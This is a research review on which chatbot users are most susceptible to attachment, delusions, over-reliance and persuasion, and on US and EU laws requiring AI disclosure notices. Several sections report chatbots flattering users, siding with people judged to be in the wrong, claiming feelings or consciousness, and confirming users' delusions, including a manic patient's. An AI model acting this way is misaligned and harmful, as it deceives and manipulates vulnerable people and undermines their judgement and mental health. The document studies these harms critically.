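Users have some control over this behaviour. In simulated conversations, models without the steering vector changed their style by about four points out of ten when a user told them, for example, to act more like a tool. But people in the trial found the warm AI more engaging from the first day, so those who would benefit most from a less warm chatbot may not want to ask for it.

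## Which users are most susceptible to emotional influence?

People who use the same chatbot for equally long can react to it very differently. In Chandra and colleagues' five-week study, about 40% of those who confided in an AI ended up feeling attached to it. The 28-day ChatGPT trial discussed in the last section was partly an attempt to find out why some users become attached and others don't.

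### Assigned chatbots and chosen hours

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main trial, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 981 participants a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open) and a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice). They tracked loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

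According to the revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, dependence, problematic use, or time spent with other people. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four, whichever group they were in.

These results are compatible because only the first comes from random assignment. The researchers assigned how people talked to ChatGPT, but people chose how long to continue past the required five minutes. The trial therefore can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier. It also can't show whether ChatGPT made the average person lonelier, because every group used it.

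The trial had about 330 people using each mode, so by a rough calculation it could easily have missed differences smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences. For example, voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, although this advantage shrank with heavy use. The revised abstract no longer reports any such effects, so they are a poor basis for choosing one mode over another.

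Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it as a potential friend, were more dependent on it and had more problematic use. They measured trust at the end of the trial, so people may have come to trust ChatGPT because they grew dependent on it, although Fabes and colleagues describe the link as an effect of "baseline trust". People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended the trial lonelier, and that tendency is more likely than trust to have existed beforehand. Exploratory analyses like these test many possible links, so they tend to find some by chance.

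### Are lonely people more susceptible?

Lonely people may benefit most from a companion that always answers, but they may also be the most harmed by it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year to see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the participants lived in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, and answered up to four surveys, four months apart. In any one survey, 26% to 30% said they used chatbots for social purposes, such as company or advice on life decisions.

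People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for these purposes by the next. People whose use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk says both effects were small and about the same size. He cautions against calling this a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and more interested in chatbots.

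The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a later fall in connection. The claim that chatbots make people lonelier therefore depends on a single question about emotional isolation. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory.

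Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether chatbots make people lonelier. 404 Media describes one with 300 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, they messaged a randomly chosen fellow student every day, messaged a supportive chatbot, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student, and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier.

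Loneliness predicts fairly consistently who will turn to a chatbot, but much less consistently who will be harmed by one. To show that lonely people are more susceptible, researchers would have to find that the same chatbot affects them more than it affects others, and the evidence for this is mixed. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which people who used AI companions tended to report greater wellbeing, especially if they were among the loneliest. It also cites research linking intensive, confiding use and weak human support to lower wellbeing. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users found that people with few social contacts who used the app to make virtual friends had a poor sense of wellbeing.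 These findings are all correlations, so they don't show that the companions caused the differences.

### Attachment style, anthropomorphism and other traits

Attachment style is a person's usual way of relating to those they are close to, such as how readily they come to rely on them or how much they fear being left. Fang and colleagues highlight its link with loneliness after a month of using ChatGPT, although dependence on the chatbot might seem a more obvious result. People who attach easily might have felt lonelier after that month even without ChatGPT. Circumstances also matter. Fabes and colleagues describe research on Replika users who formed attachments when they were distressed and isolated and the companion offered them support.

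The tendency to anthropomorphise has better support. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is the 21-day trial that compared an AI companion with word games. Among those who used the companion, people who wanted more social connection saw it as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships. This matches the theory that people anthropomorphise when they want company. But the trial randomised only who got the companion, not how human it seemed to them, so something else about these users could explain the link. A greater impact is also not necessarily harmful.

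The evidence on other traits is thinner:

- Fabes and colleagues cite research in which openness to experience and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) changed how people responded to chatbots. Personality scores did little to help Shen and colleagues predict changes in people's opinions, though feelings may be a different matter.
- In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that women ended the trial socialising slightly less than men. People who heard a voice of the other gender ended it lonelier and more dependent.
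- Age made some difference in the experiments on politeness to computers and on AI labels, but those experiments did not measure attachment.
- People who use chatbots more often report stronger attachment in a survey cited by Fabes and colleagues. The attachment went with greater wellbeing, but also with a less clear sense of self. Frequent use may be a result of attachment as much as a cause.

### Types of user

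Looking at one trait at a time can miss combinations, such as being lonely but wary of AI. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) looked for such combinations using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. It surveyed 467 adults in the US and UK who talked to an AI for social purposes, three quarters of them to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. The survey covered how useful people wanted the AI to be, how enriching and in tune with them they found it, how close they felt to it, and whether they thought it could feel things such as joy or fear.

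Users fell into five profiles, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. People who wanted practical help also tended to feel companionship, which fits the argument that attachment can grow out of routine use. Some people felt deep companionship without attributing a mind to the AI, so telling them that a chatbot feels nothing would not change their view.

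People in the closer profiles were much more likely to say that the AI met their need to feel cared for and connected, but the profiles were only weakly related to loneliness. An earlier typology that Sahandi and Banks list also separates dependence from loneliness. Its seven groups include "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Lonely Light" users, so a user can depend on a chatbot without seeming unhappy, or be lonely without using one much.

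It's doubtful that Sahandi and Banks's five profiles are separate types of people. They line up along a single scale of closeness, so they may be degrees of the same thing. Previous studies found between two and seven groups, depending on what the researchers measured and which devices they studied. Sahandi and Banks's data also come from a single survey of people who already used AI socially, so they can't show who moves from one profile to another or who would never have started.

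### The same person in different circumstances

Fabes and colleagues argue that a list of traits could never be enough to identify the most susceptible users. Their User-In-Context framework adapts the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's theory, which explains children's development through the settings around them. The framework puts the user and a chatbot that adjusts to them at the centre. The surrounding layers are the immediate situation (voice or text, alone or with others), the links between home, work and school, the chatbot company's decisions, the wider culture, and time.

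Time matters partly because the chatbot changes as well as the user. A chatbot with memory adapts to what a person likes, so after hundreds of conversations that person is responding to something their own behaviour helped to create. An unannounced update or a new paywall from the company may also change the relationship, even if the user hasn't changed.

The framework can guide research but doesn't yet make precise predictions. It names dozens of factors without establishing how much each one matters, so almost any result would fit it. Still, experiments support its main claim. Kirk and colleagues changed how attached people became by varying the AI's warmth, and making people feel lonely can make them anthropomorphise more.

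### Teenagers

Most experiments so far have recruited adults. Adolescents are still learning how to handle conflict, intimacy and rejection, so a companion that never needs anything in return could affect them differently. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) studied over-reliance on AI companions in 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17.

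Many of these users knew they were talking to an AI. One knew the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Some characters encourage such guilt by acting upset when a user mentions going away. Another user had a panic attack on waking up to find the site down, and a third kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress.

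One account describes a user who sometimes remembered an event but had trouble deciding whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. A person can know during a role-play that it is fiction and still lose track of where the memory came from. Other users noticed that they were starting to behave more like the characters they played than they were comfortable with.

Some teenagers also benefited. One found it less awkward to try out different pronouns with a chatbot than with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. Role-play can be practice for relationships or a replacement for them, and the same user might use it for both.

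The posts can't show how common over-reliance is, because the researchers searched for terms that suggest attachment, distress or loss of control. They also didn't verify anyone's age, but used GPT-4o-mini to infer it from clues such as mentions of parents and school. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model missed about a quarter of those that should have counted as teenage. The study had no adults for comparison, so it doesn't show that teenagers are more susceptible. The adult Reddit users who grieved for companions they knew weren't real described much the same experience.

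### Delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds on to despite strong evidence against it. The press often calls delusions involving chatbots "AI psychosis", but psychosis can also include hallucinations and disorganised thinking.

AI-related psychosis seems to be rare, even among psychiatric patients. After doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, they searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). AI-related psychosis was most common in people having their first psychotic episode, who made up 61% of cases (Dolan, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, 2026). Doctors may ask new patients more questions about what led up to their illness, which would inflate that share. But if the pattern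 is real, many of the people at greatest risk have no diagnosis and so may not know they are at risk.

Accounts from users and their families also suggest that people with no known history of mental illness can be harmed. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, 95 of them first-hand. Only 32.4% mentioned previous mental illness and 5.9% mentioned previous psychosis, although some people may have left out an illness or not known about it.

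### What do people with these delusions believe about the chatbot?

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All 19 at some point treated the chatbot as sentient and as a person with moral standing. One told the chatbot it was "as self aware as I am as a human".

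That user clearly knew they were not typing to a human, but had a false belief about what an AI is. All 19 discussed themes such as awakening, consciousness or superintelligence, and some devised rituals to keep "their" chatbot's personality alive. A label saying "you are talking to an AI" would not have contradicted any of this. These users had the most basic part of critical distance, knowing that the system is an AI, and still developed delusions about what it was.

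The chatbots often encouraged them. The chatbots claimed or implied feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to do this within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. This doesn't show that romance kept people talking, since people absorbed in a conversation may both talk longer and grow more affectionate.

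The finding that all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient should be interpreted with some caution. Many of the users came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. A language model coded the messages, and it agreed with the majority human judgment on 77.9% of a test sample. A few messages among thousands were enough to count a user as treating the chatbot as sentient.

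In the larger set of reports, belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, but it appeared in only 47 of the 102 cases with delusions. Other cases involved religion or a supposed scientific discovery. Some of the people in those cases may have thought the chatbot was conscious without mentioning it, but a person doesn't have to believe that to be misled.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually moved on to deeply personal matters. Within eight weeks he had become severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. His delusions were about his own importance, not about ChatGPT being alive, and ChatGPT kept confirming them. If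 he made a mistake about the chatbot, it was probably treating its agreement as evidence that he was right. Someone can make that mistake even while thinking of a chatbot as only a tool.

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses two people who died by suicide after long relationships with chatbots. It argues that their behaviour is hard to explain unless they believed, at least implicitly, that the chatbot was conscious. This inference is weak because people can grieve for a companion they consider artificial. Strong feelings for a chatbot therefore don't show that someone implicitly believes it is conscious.

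It is also unclear how much chatbots cause these delusions. People with psychosis have long built new technology into their beliefs, and Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients who thought an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Mania can make people talk, write and plan day and night, so heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom. Drugs can also contribute. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania was substance-induced, but whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

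Unlike the machine of 1919, a chatbot replies to the user. *Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people, proposes a feedback loop in which a user's unusual idea and a chatbot's flattering reply strengthen each other. It suggests the risk is greatest for isolated people and those whose illness affects how they test beliefs against reality. This is plausible, and chatbots validated the person's beliefs in about half of the 102 delusional cases. A chatbot could therefore make an episode worse even if it didn't start it.

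### Is anyone immune?

Østergaard's patient had no personal or family history of mental illness, no history of drug use and no sign of physical disease, so a doctor checking for the usual warning signs beforehand would have found none. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. One case can't prove that ChatGPT made a healthy man ill, since a first manic episode often comes in a person's twenties anyway.

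Traits predict outcomes too weakly to identify a safe group. The share of variation that a trait explains is the square of its correlation with the outcome, so even a correlation of 0.3 would explain only 9% of the differences between people. Researchers also can't add together the shares for different traits. Fabes and colleagues cite evidence that lonelier people also anthropomorphise more and trust chatbots more, so adding up all three would count some of the same variation more than once. To get a sound total, researchers would have to measure every trait in the same people before they first used a chatbot, then follow them for long enough to see who became dependent.

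Knowing the risk doesn't guarantee safety. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 827 AI companion users in which respondents widely acknowledged the risk of dependency. Some people are clearly much less affected than others, and most users will never have a delusion or grieve for a chatbot. But a person who felt nothing after a month of short chats has shown only that they could resist that chatbot at that point in their life.

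## Who trusts and relies on chatbots too much?

Someone who feels nothing for a chatbot can still believe it too readily. Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is behavior, such as acting on advice. A driver who doubts a navigation app but takes its route anyway relies on it without much trust.

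Over-reliance means accepting an AI's wrong answers, and the over-reliance rate is the share of them that a user accepts. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI's right answers, and the under-reliance rate is the share of them that the user rejects.

### Why blanket scepticism costs accuracy

Suppose two people each ask an AI the same 100 questions, and it gets 80 right. Assume that a user who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one, and that a user who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one.

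| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Over-reliance rate | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |
| Under-reliance rate | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 24 ÷ 80 = 30% |
| Final score | 76 + 6 = 82 | 56 + 14 = 70 |

Because B is more sceptical, B catches eight more of the AI's wrong answers but also rejects 20 more right ones, and so scores 12 points lower. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 80. Scepticism is therefore useful only when people apply it mainly to wrong answers.

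The best level of scepticism also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right only half the time and both users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, B would still score 70 but A would drop to 62.5. Their scores would be equal if the AI were right about 62% of the time. The score also counts all mistakes equally. B's caution would do more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer were more than two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be with drug doses.

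### A quiz with a misleading partner

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of mistake. In the study, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, with a reward for accuracy. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a partner, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for being persuasive. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

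| Partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Another participant | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

People accepted wrong answers from Claude 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for wrong answers from human partners. They rejected Claude's right answers much less often (11.4% of the time by the paper's measure of compliance, or 17.6% by its measure of accuracy).

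The over-reliance rate overstates Claude's influence, though, because people working alone already chose the wrong answer 29.8% of the time. Claude's misleading arguments raised that rate by about 15 percentage points, while its truthful ones raised accuracy by about 12. On these figures, a chatbot would have to be right a little more than 55% of the time to improve accuracy overall. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave similar results on questions that included finance and conspiracy theories. Truthful arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and misleading ones lowered it by 17.5.

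Quiz takers became a little more selective over time. With each question, they followed Claude's wrong arguments about 1.6 percentage points less often, while their response to its right ones barely changed. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. However, a partner that misleads people on half of all questions is much easier to catch than a chatbot that is usually right.

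Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude was more persuasive than human partners partly because its wording was more confident. It used more words like "completely" and "totally", and people complied more with partners who used them. The researchers did not randomly vary the wording, so something else about these messages may have persuaded people.

### Do people learn when not to listen?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes experiments in which people could learn from an assistant's record. In one, participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed four of them with GPT-4.5, which argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. For the fifth discussion, the researchers chose a question that the person had answered correctly and with great confidence, and GPT-4.5 argued for the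 wrong answer. The table shows the share of people who gave up their right answer.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each chat | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The assistant's record made a large difference, in both directions, when people received feedback, but no significant difference when they didn't. People who had seen the assistant proved right four times were the easiest to mislead on the fifth question. They had learned from the feedback how reliable the assistant had been, but this didn't help them spot its first mistake.

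People who got no feedback still noticed some of the errors. When they disagreed with the assistant in the first four chats, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But when an assistant kept making bad arguments, they didn't start treating it as a bad adviser. Outside a laboratory, people often ask chatbots about things they can't easily check, so they may rarely get feedback that would change their minds about a chatbot.

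In another of the experiments, participants who had learned that the assistant was wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% adopted its answer to a final question that they had been unsure about. The researchers estimated that around 40% would have switched by chance, so the assistant still somewhat influenced people who said they didn't trust it.

People did not need time to build up trust, either. In the fourth experiment, they chatted with an adviser that was either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which. In the first chat, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. By the end, 94% of the people who had talked to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI. Unlike the participants in the quiz, these participants had no money at stake, and they might have been more careful if they had.

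### General trust in machines

Some people expect more of AI than others do, even before they have seen it do anything. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured people's general readiness to trust automation on a five-point scale. For each extra point on the scale, people expected AI accuracy to be about 7 to 8 points higher out of 100. High expectations are mistaken only if the AI falls short of them, but they may influence what people do. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites research in which more trusting students followed an AI's recommendations more readily. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes et al., 2025) describes a survey in which knowledge workers who were more confident in an AI put less effort into critical analysis.

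Existing attitudes also mattered far more than a disclaimer in *AI talking science*, a study by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues. In October 2023, they showed 508 German adults a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. One group also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. The effect size for trustworthiness was 0.07 for the disclaimer and 0.55 for people's attitudes to chatbots, where the researchers counted 0.1 as small and 0.4 as large. Frequent users and people who already approved of nanoparticles in sunscreen also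 trusted the chatbot more.

Many people may have ignored the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about it, but excluding those who failed did not change the result. The link with attitudes is weaker evidence because the researchers asked about attitudes after people had read the conversation. A good impression of this chatbot could have improved their opinion of chatbots in general. The chatbot's information was correct, so trusting it was not over-reliance, and a more effective disclaimer might have made people wrongly doubt it.

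Greussing and colleagues' second experiment, with 1,059 people, had no disclaimer and compared the chatbot with a human scientist who gave the same information. The scientist scored 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. The researchers had expected the chatbot to score higher because of the "machine heuristic", a tendency to assume that machines are more objective than people. People therefore don't always trust machines more than humans. The adviser experiment compared GPT-5 with strangers who had no special knowledge, and it would probably have done less well against a professor.

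### Enjoying thought, knowing the subject and feeling sure

"Need for cognition", psychologists' term for the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is one of the better-supported predictors of who resists a wrong AI. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* cites several studies in which people with a higher need for cognition relied less on incorrect recommendations. In the pooled results of three of the experiments with consistently wrong or right assistants, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. That is a small difference, given that the assistants often persuaded more than half of the people who disagreed with them.

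Need for cognition seems to affect what people do with an AI's answer more than whether they ask for one. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), it did not predict whether people used AI on a task, but a favourable attitude to AI did.

Self-rated experience in a subject didn't help people resist the assistants, as mentioned earlier, but that is a judgement about a whole field. Knowing the answer to the particular question did help, provided that people were sure of it. The researchers modelled how confidence affected persuasion across their experiments:

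| What the person believed at first | Persuaded if 50% confident | Persuaded if 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 82% | 60% |
| The wrong answer | 83% | 77% |

Confidence made people much harder to talk out of a right answer, but only slightly harder to talk out of a wrong one. User B lacked this selective resistance. The discussion seems to have helped, because the difference disappeared when the assistant stated an answer without arguing for it. Even so, an AI that could persuade 60% of people who were right and nearly certain would do great damage if it were often wrong. Confidence is also a poor guide to who is right, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

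There is little evidence on whether age matters. Participants in the first three of these experiments were students, with an average age of about 21 where it was reported, while those in the fourth averaged 37. Both groups adjusted to an AI's record when they got feedback, but the experiments were not designed to compare ages. The older group always got feedback, so the results can't show whether older adults would be misled as easily as the students were without it.

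### Does AI literacy help?

AI literacy means knowing what AI systems can and can't do and being able to use them well. Whether studies find that it reduces over-reliance depends on how they measure literacy. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a review found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which tested what people could do. The others asked people to rate themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports only limited agreement between self-ratings and tests.

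People who rate their own AI literacy more highly do not reliably use AI more wisely. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of AI during a science task nor how well they did. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people with higher self-rated AI literacy had higher expectations of the AI's accuracy before they had seen any results.

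In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve it. Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of those who had first approved the money, between 54% and 60% changed their minds, depending on the assistant's style.

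People who said they were more familiar with AI trusted the assistant's competence less, but they were more likely to end up agreeing with it. Yazan and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. These people may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's advice, or they may have accepted a useful argument from a source they didn't think much of. Neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer, so the result shows that these people relied on the assistant more, but not that they relied on it too much.

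Results may differ when studies test what people actually know about AI. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people who scored lower on objective tests of AI literacy were more receptive to AI, though being receptive isn't the same as accepting wrong answers. The best argument for AI literacy is therefore that real knowledge makes people less easily impressed by AI, while only thinking one has it offers no clear protection. Whether teaching people about AI reduces their mistakes depends on what they learn.

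### Chatbots that take the user's side

The assistants in most of these experiments argued against what people thought, but commercial chatbots often agree with their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models for this kind of sycophancy in 2025. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

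Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that justified or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions as either reasonable or unreasonable. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a seven-point scale, when the AI took their side.

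| Conflict | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with an AI or human named as the author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When people wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering reply. One likely reason is that flattering replies less often mentioned the other person or considered their point of view.

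These differences do not measure the effect of flattery alone, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. Some of the gap must come from telling the other group they were wrong, which would make many people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear who was right in the disputes discussed in the live chats, so some people who felt surer of themselves may have had good reason. The imagined disputes are better evidence of a harmful effect, because a crowd of outsiders had already judged the person to be wrong.

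### Do people see a flattering chatbot as biased?

People mostly don't seem to notice when a chatbot flatters them. In a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". An early version of the paper (2025) reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical AI. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering AI more, and were more willing to ask it similar questions again.

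The people who saw their adviser as more objective were also the most affected by flattery. Their sense of being in the right rose more, and their willingness to make amends fell more. The researchers did not assign these perceptions at random, so it is unclear whether they came before or after the flattery took effect. Someone pleased to be told that they had done nothing wrong may have then decided that the adviser was impartial.

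People trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a human had written it, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much. The effects also persisted when Cheng and colleagues controlled for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI. In the first experiment, however, the flattery was more effective on people with a favourable attitude to AI, which fits the evidence that general trust in AI makes people easier to influence.

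*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that people can scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. This may make agreement hard to resist. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner, and is told they were, has little reason to check its argument for flaws.

Later research conflicts on whether compliments make an AI more persuasive when it disagrees with the user. In the experiments with consistently right or wrong assistants, an assistant that flattered people in its opening message had about 2.5 times the odds of changing their minds. This held after the researchers accounted for how the person had opened the conversation, but they had not assigned the flattery at random. Yazan and colleagues did assign praise at random, having some assistants greet people with phrases such as "Great question" and add friendly emojis.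 This style made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points out of 100, when it didn't tailor its explanations to the person's job or hobbies. They suggest that the praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that the emojis made the assistant seem less competent.

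## Do reminders, warnings and training protect users?

Lawmakers worried about chatbots have relied mainly on notices. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve US state laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

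### What operators must tell users

| Rule | Who gets a notice | When | What it must make clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (since August 2026) | Everyone, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | They are interacting with an AI |
| New York (since November 2025) | Every user of an AI companion | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours in a continuing chat | They are not communicating with a human |
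| California, SB 243 (2025) | Anyone who would otherwise be misled | Not specified | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
| California, SB 243, extra rule for minors | Users the operator knows are under 18 | Every three hours in a continuing chat | The same, and that they should take a break |
| California, SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Users under 18 | Periodically in long chats | They are interacting with an AI, in language suited to a child |

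Under the European exception, companies don't have to tell users they are talking to an AI if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", as the European Commission's *Article 50* page puts it. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* says companies should interpret this exception narrowly. Article 50 doesn't require companies to repeat the notice or use particular words.

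New York's notice must state that the user "is not communicating with a human" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The rule covers a fairly narrow group of products. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (AGORA, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers its users, asks them unprompted questions about their emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. It may therefore not cover general-purpose assistants, even though some people come to confide in them after using them for work.

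California nearly adopted a similar rule. A July 2025 version of its bill, described in the California State Assembly's *SB 243*, would have required reminders for every user at the start and every three hours. The final law, LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires the repeated reminder only for known minors. Its replacement, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes that requirement without setting a delayed date, so the deletion would normally take effect on 1 January 2027. The new notices aren't due until 1 July 2027, so children in California may have no legal right to a repeated reminder for the first half of that year.

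All of these notices address the first part of critical distance, which is knowing that the system is an AI. California's advice to take a break also gives users a chance to think about the conversation, which might help them stay sceptical. None of the notices reveals what the operator wants, although disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence in the British experiment on political persuasion. The closest to a disclosure of intent is a clause in SB 1119 that requires operators to label any advertisement they show to a child.

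Many users will never see a repeated notice. Someone in New York who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every evening would see only one notice a day, at the start of the conversation. SB 1119 also limits children to one hour per session by default, so they would almost never see a three-hour reminder.

### The argument that reminders could backfire

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argue that reminders may fail or do harm. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's press release, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, summarises their case, and Campos-Castillo explains it in more detail to Higley (2026) in *Ask the expert*. Some steps of the argument have much better evidence than others.

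| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who use companions already know they aren't human | Direct, from interviews, forum posts and experiments |
| Some of them become strongly attached anyway | Direct |
| People confide more because the listener isn't human | Mixed: they say they feel less judged, but an experiment found no more emotional language in their messages |
| Confiding makes people feel closer | Direct for human relationships, mostly correlational for chatbots |
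| So a reminder could deepen attachment | Inferred |
| A reminder could make isolated people feel more alone | Inferred from users who are sad that their companion is artificial |
| A reminder could lead to suicidal thoughts | Inferred from a few cases |

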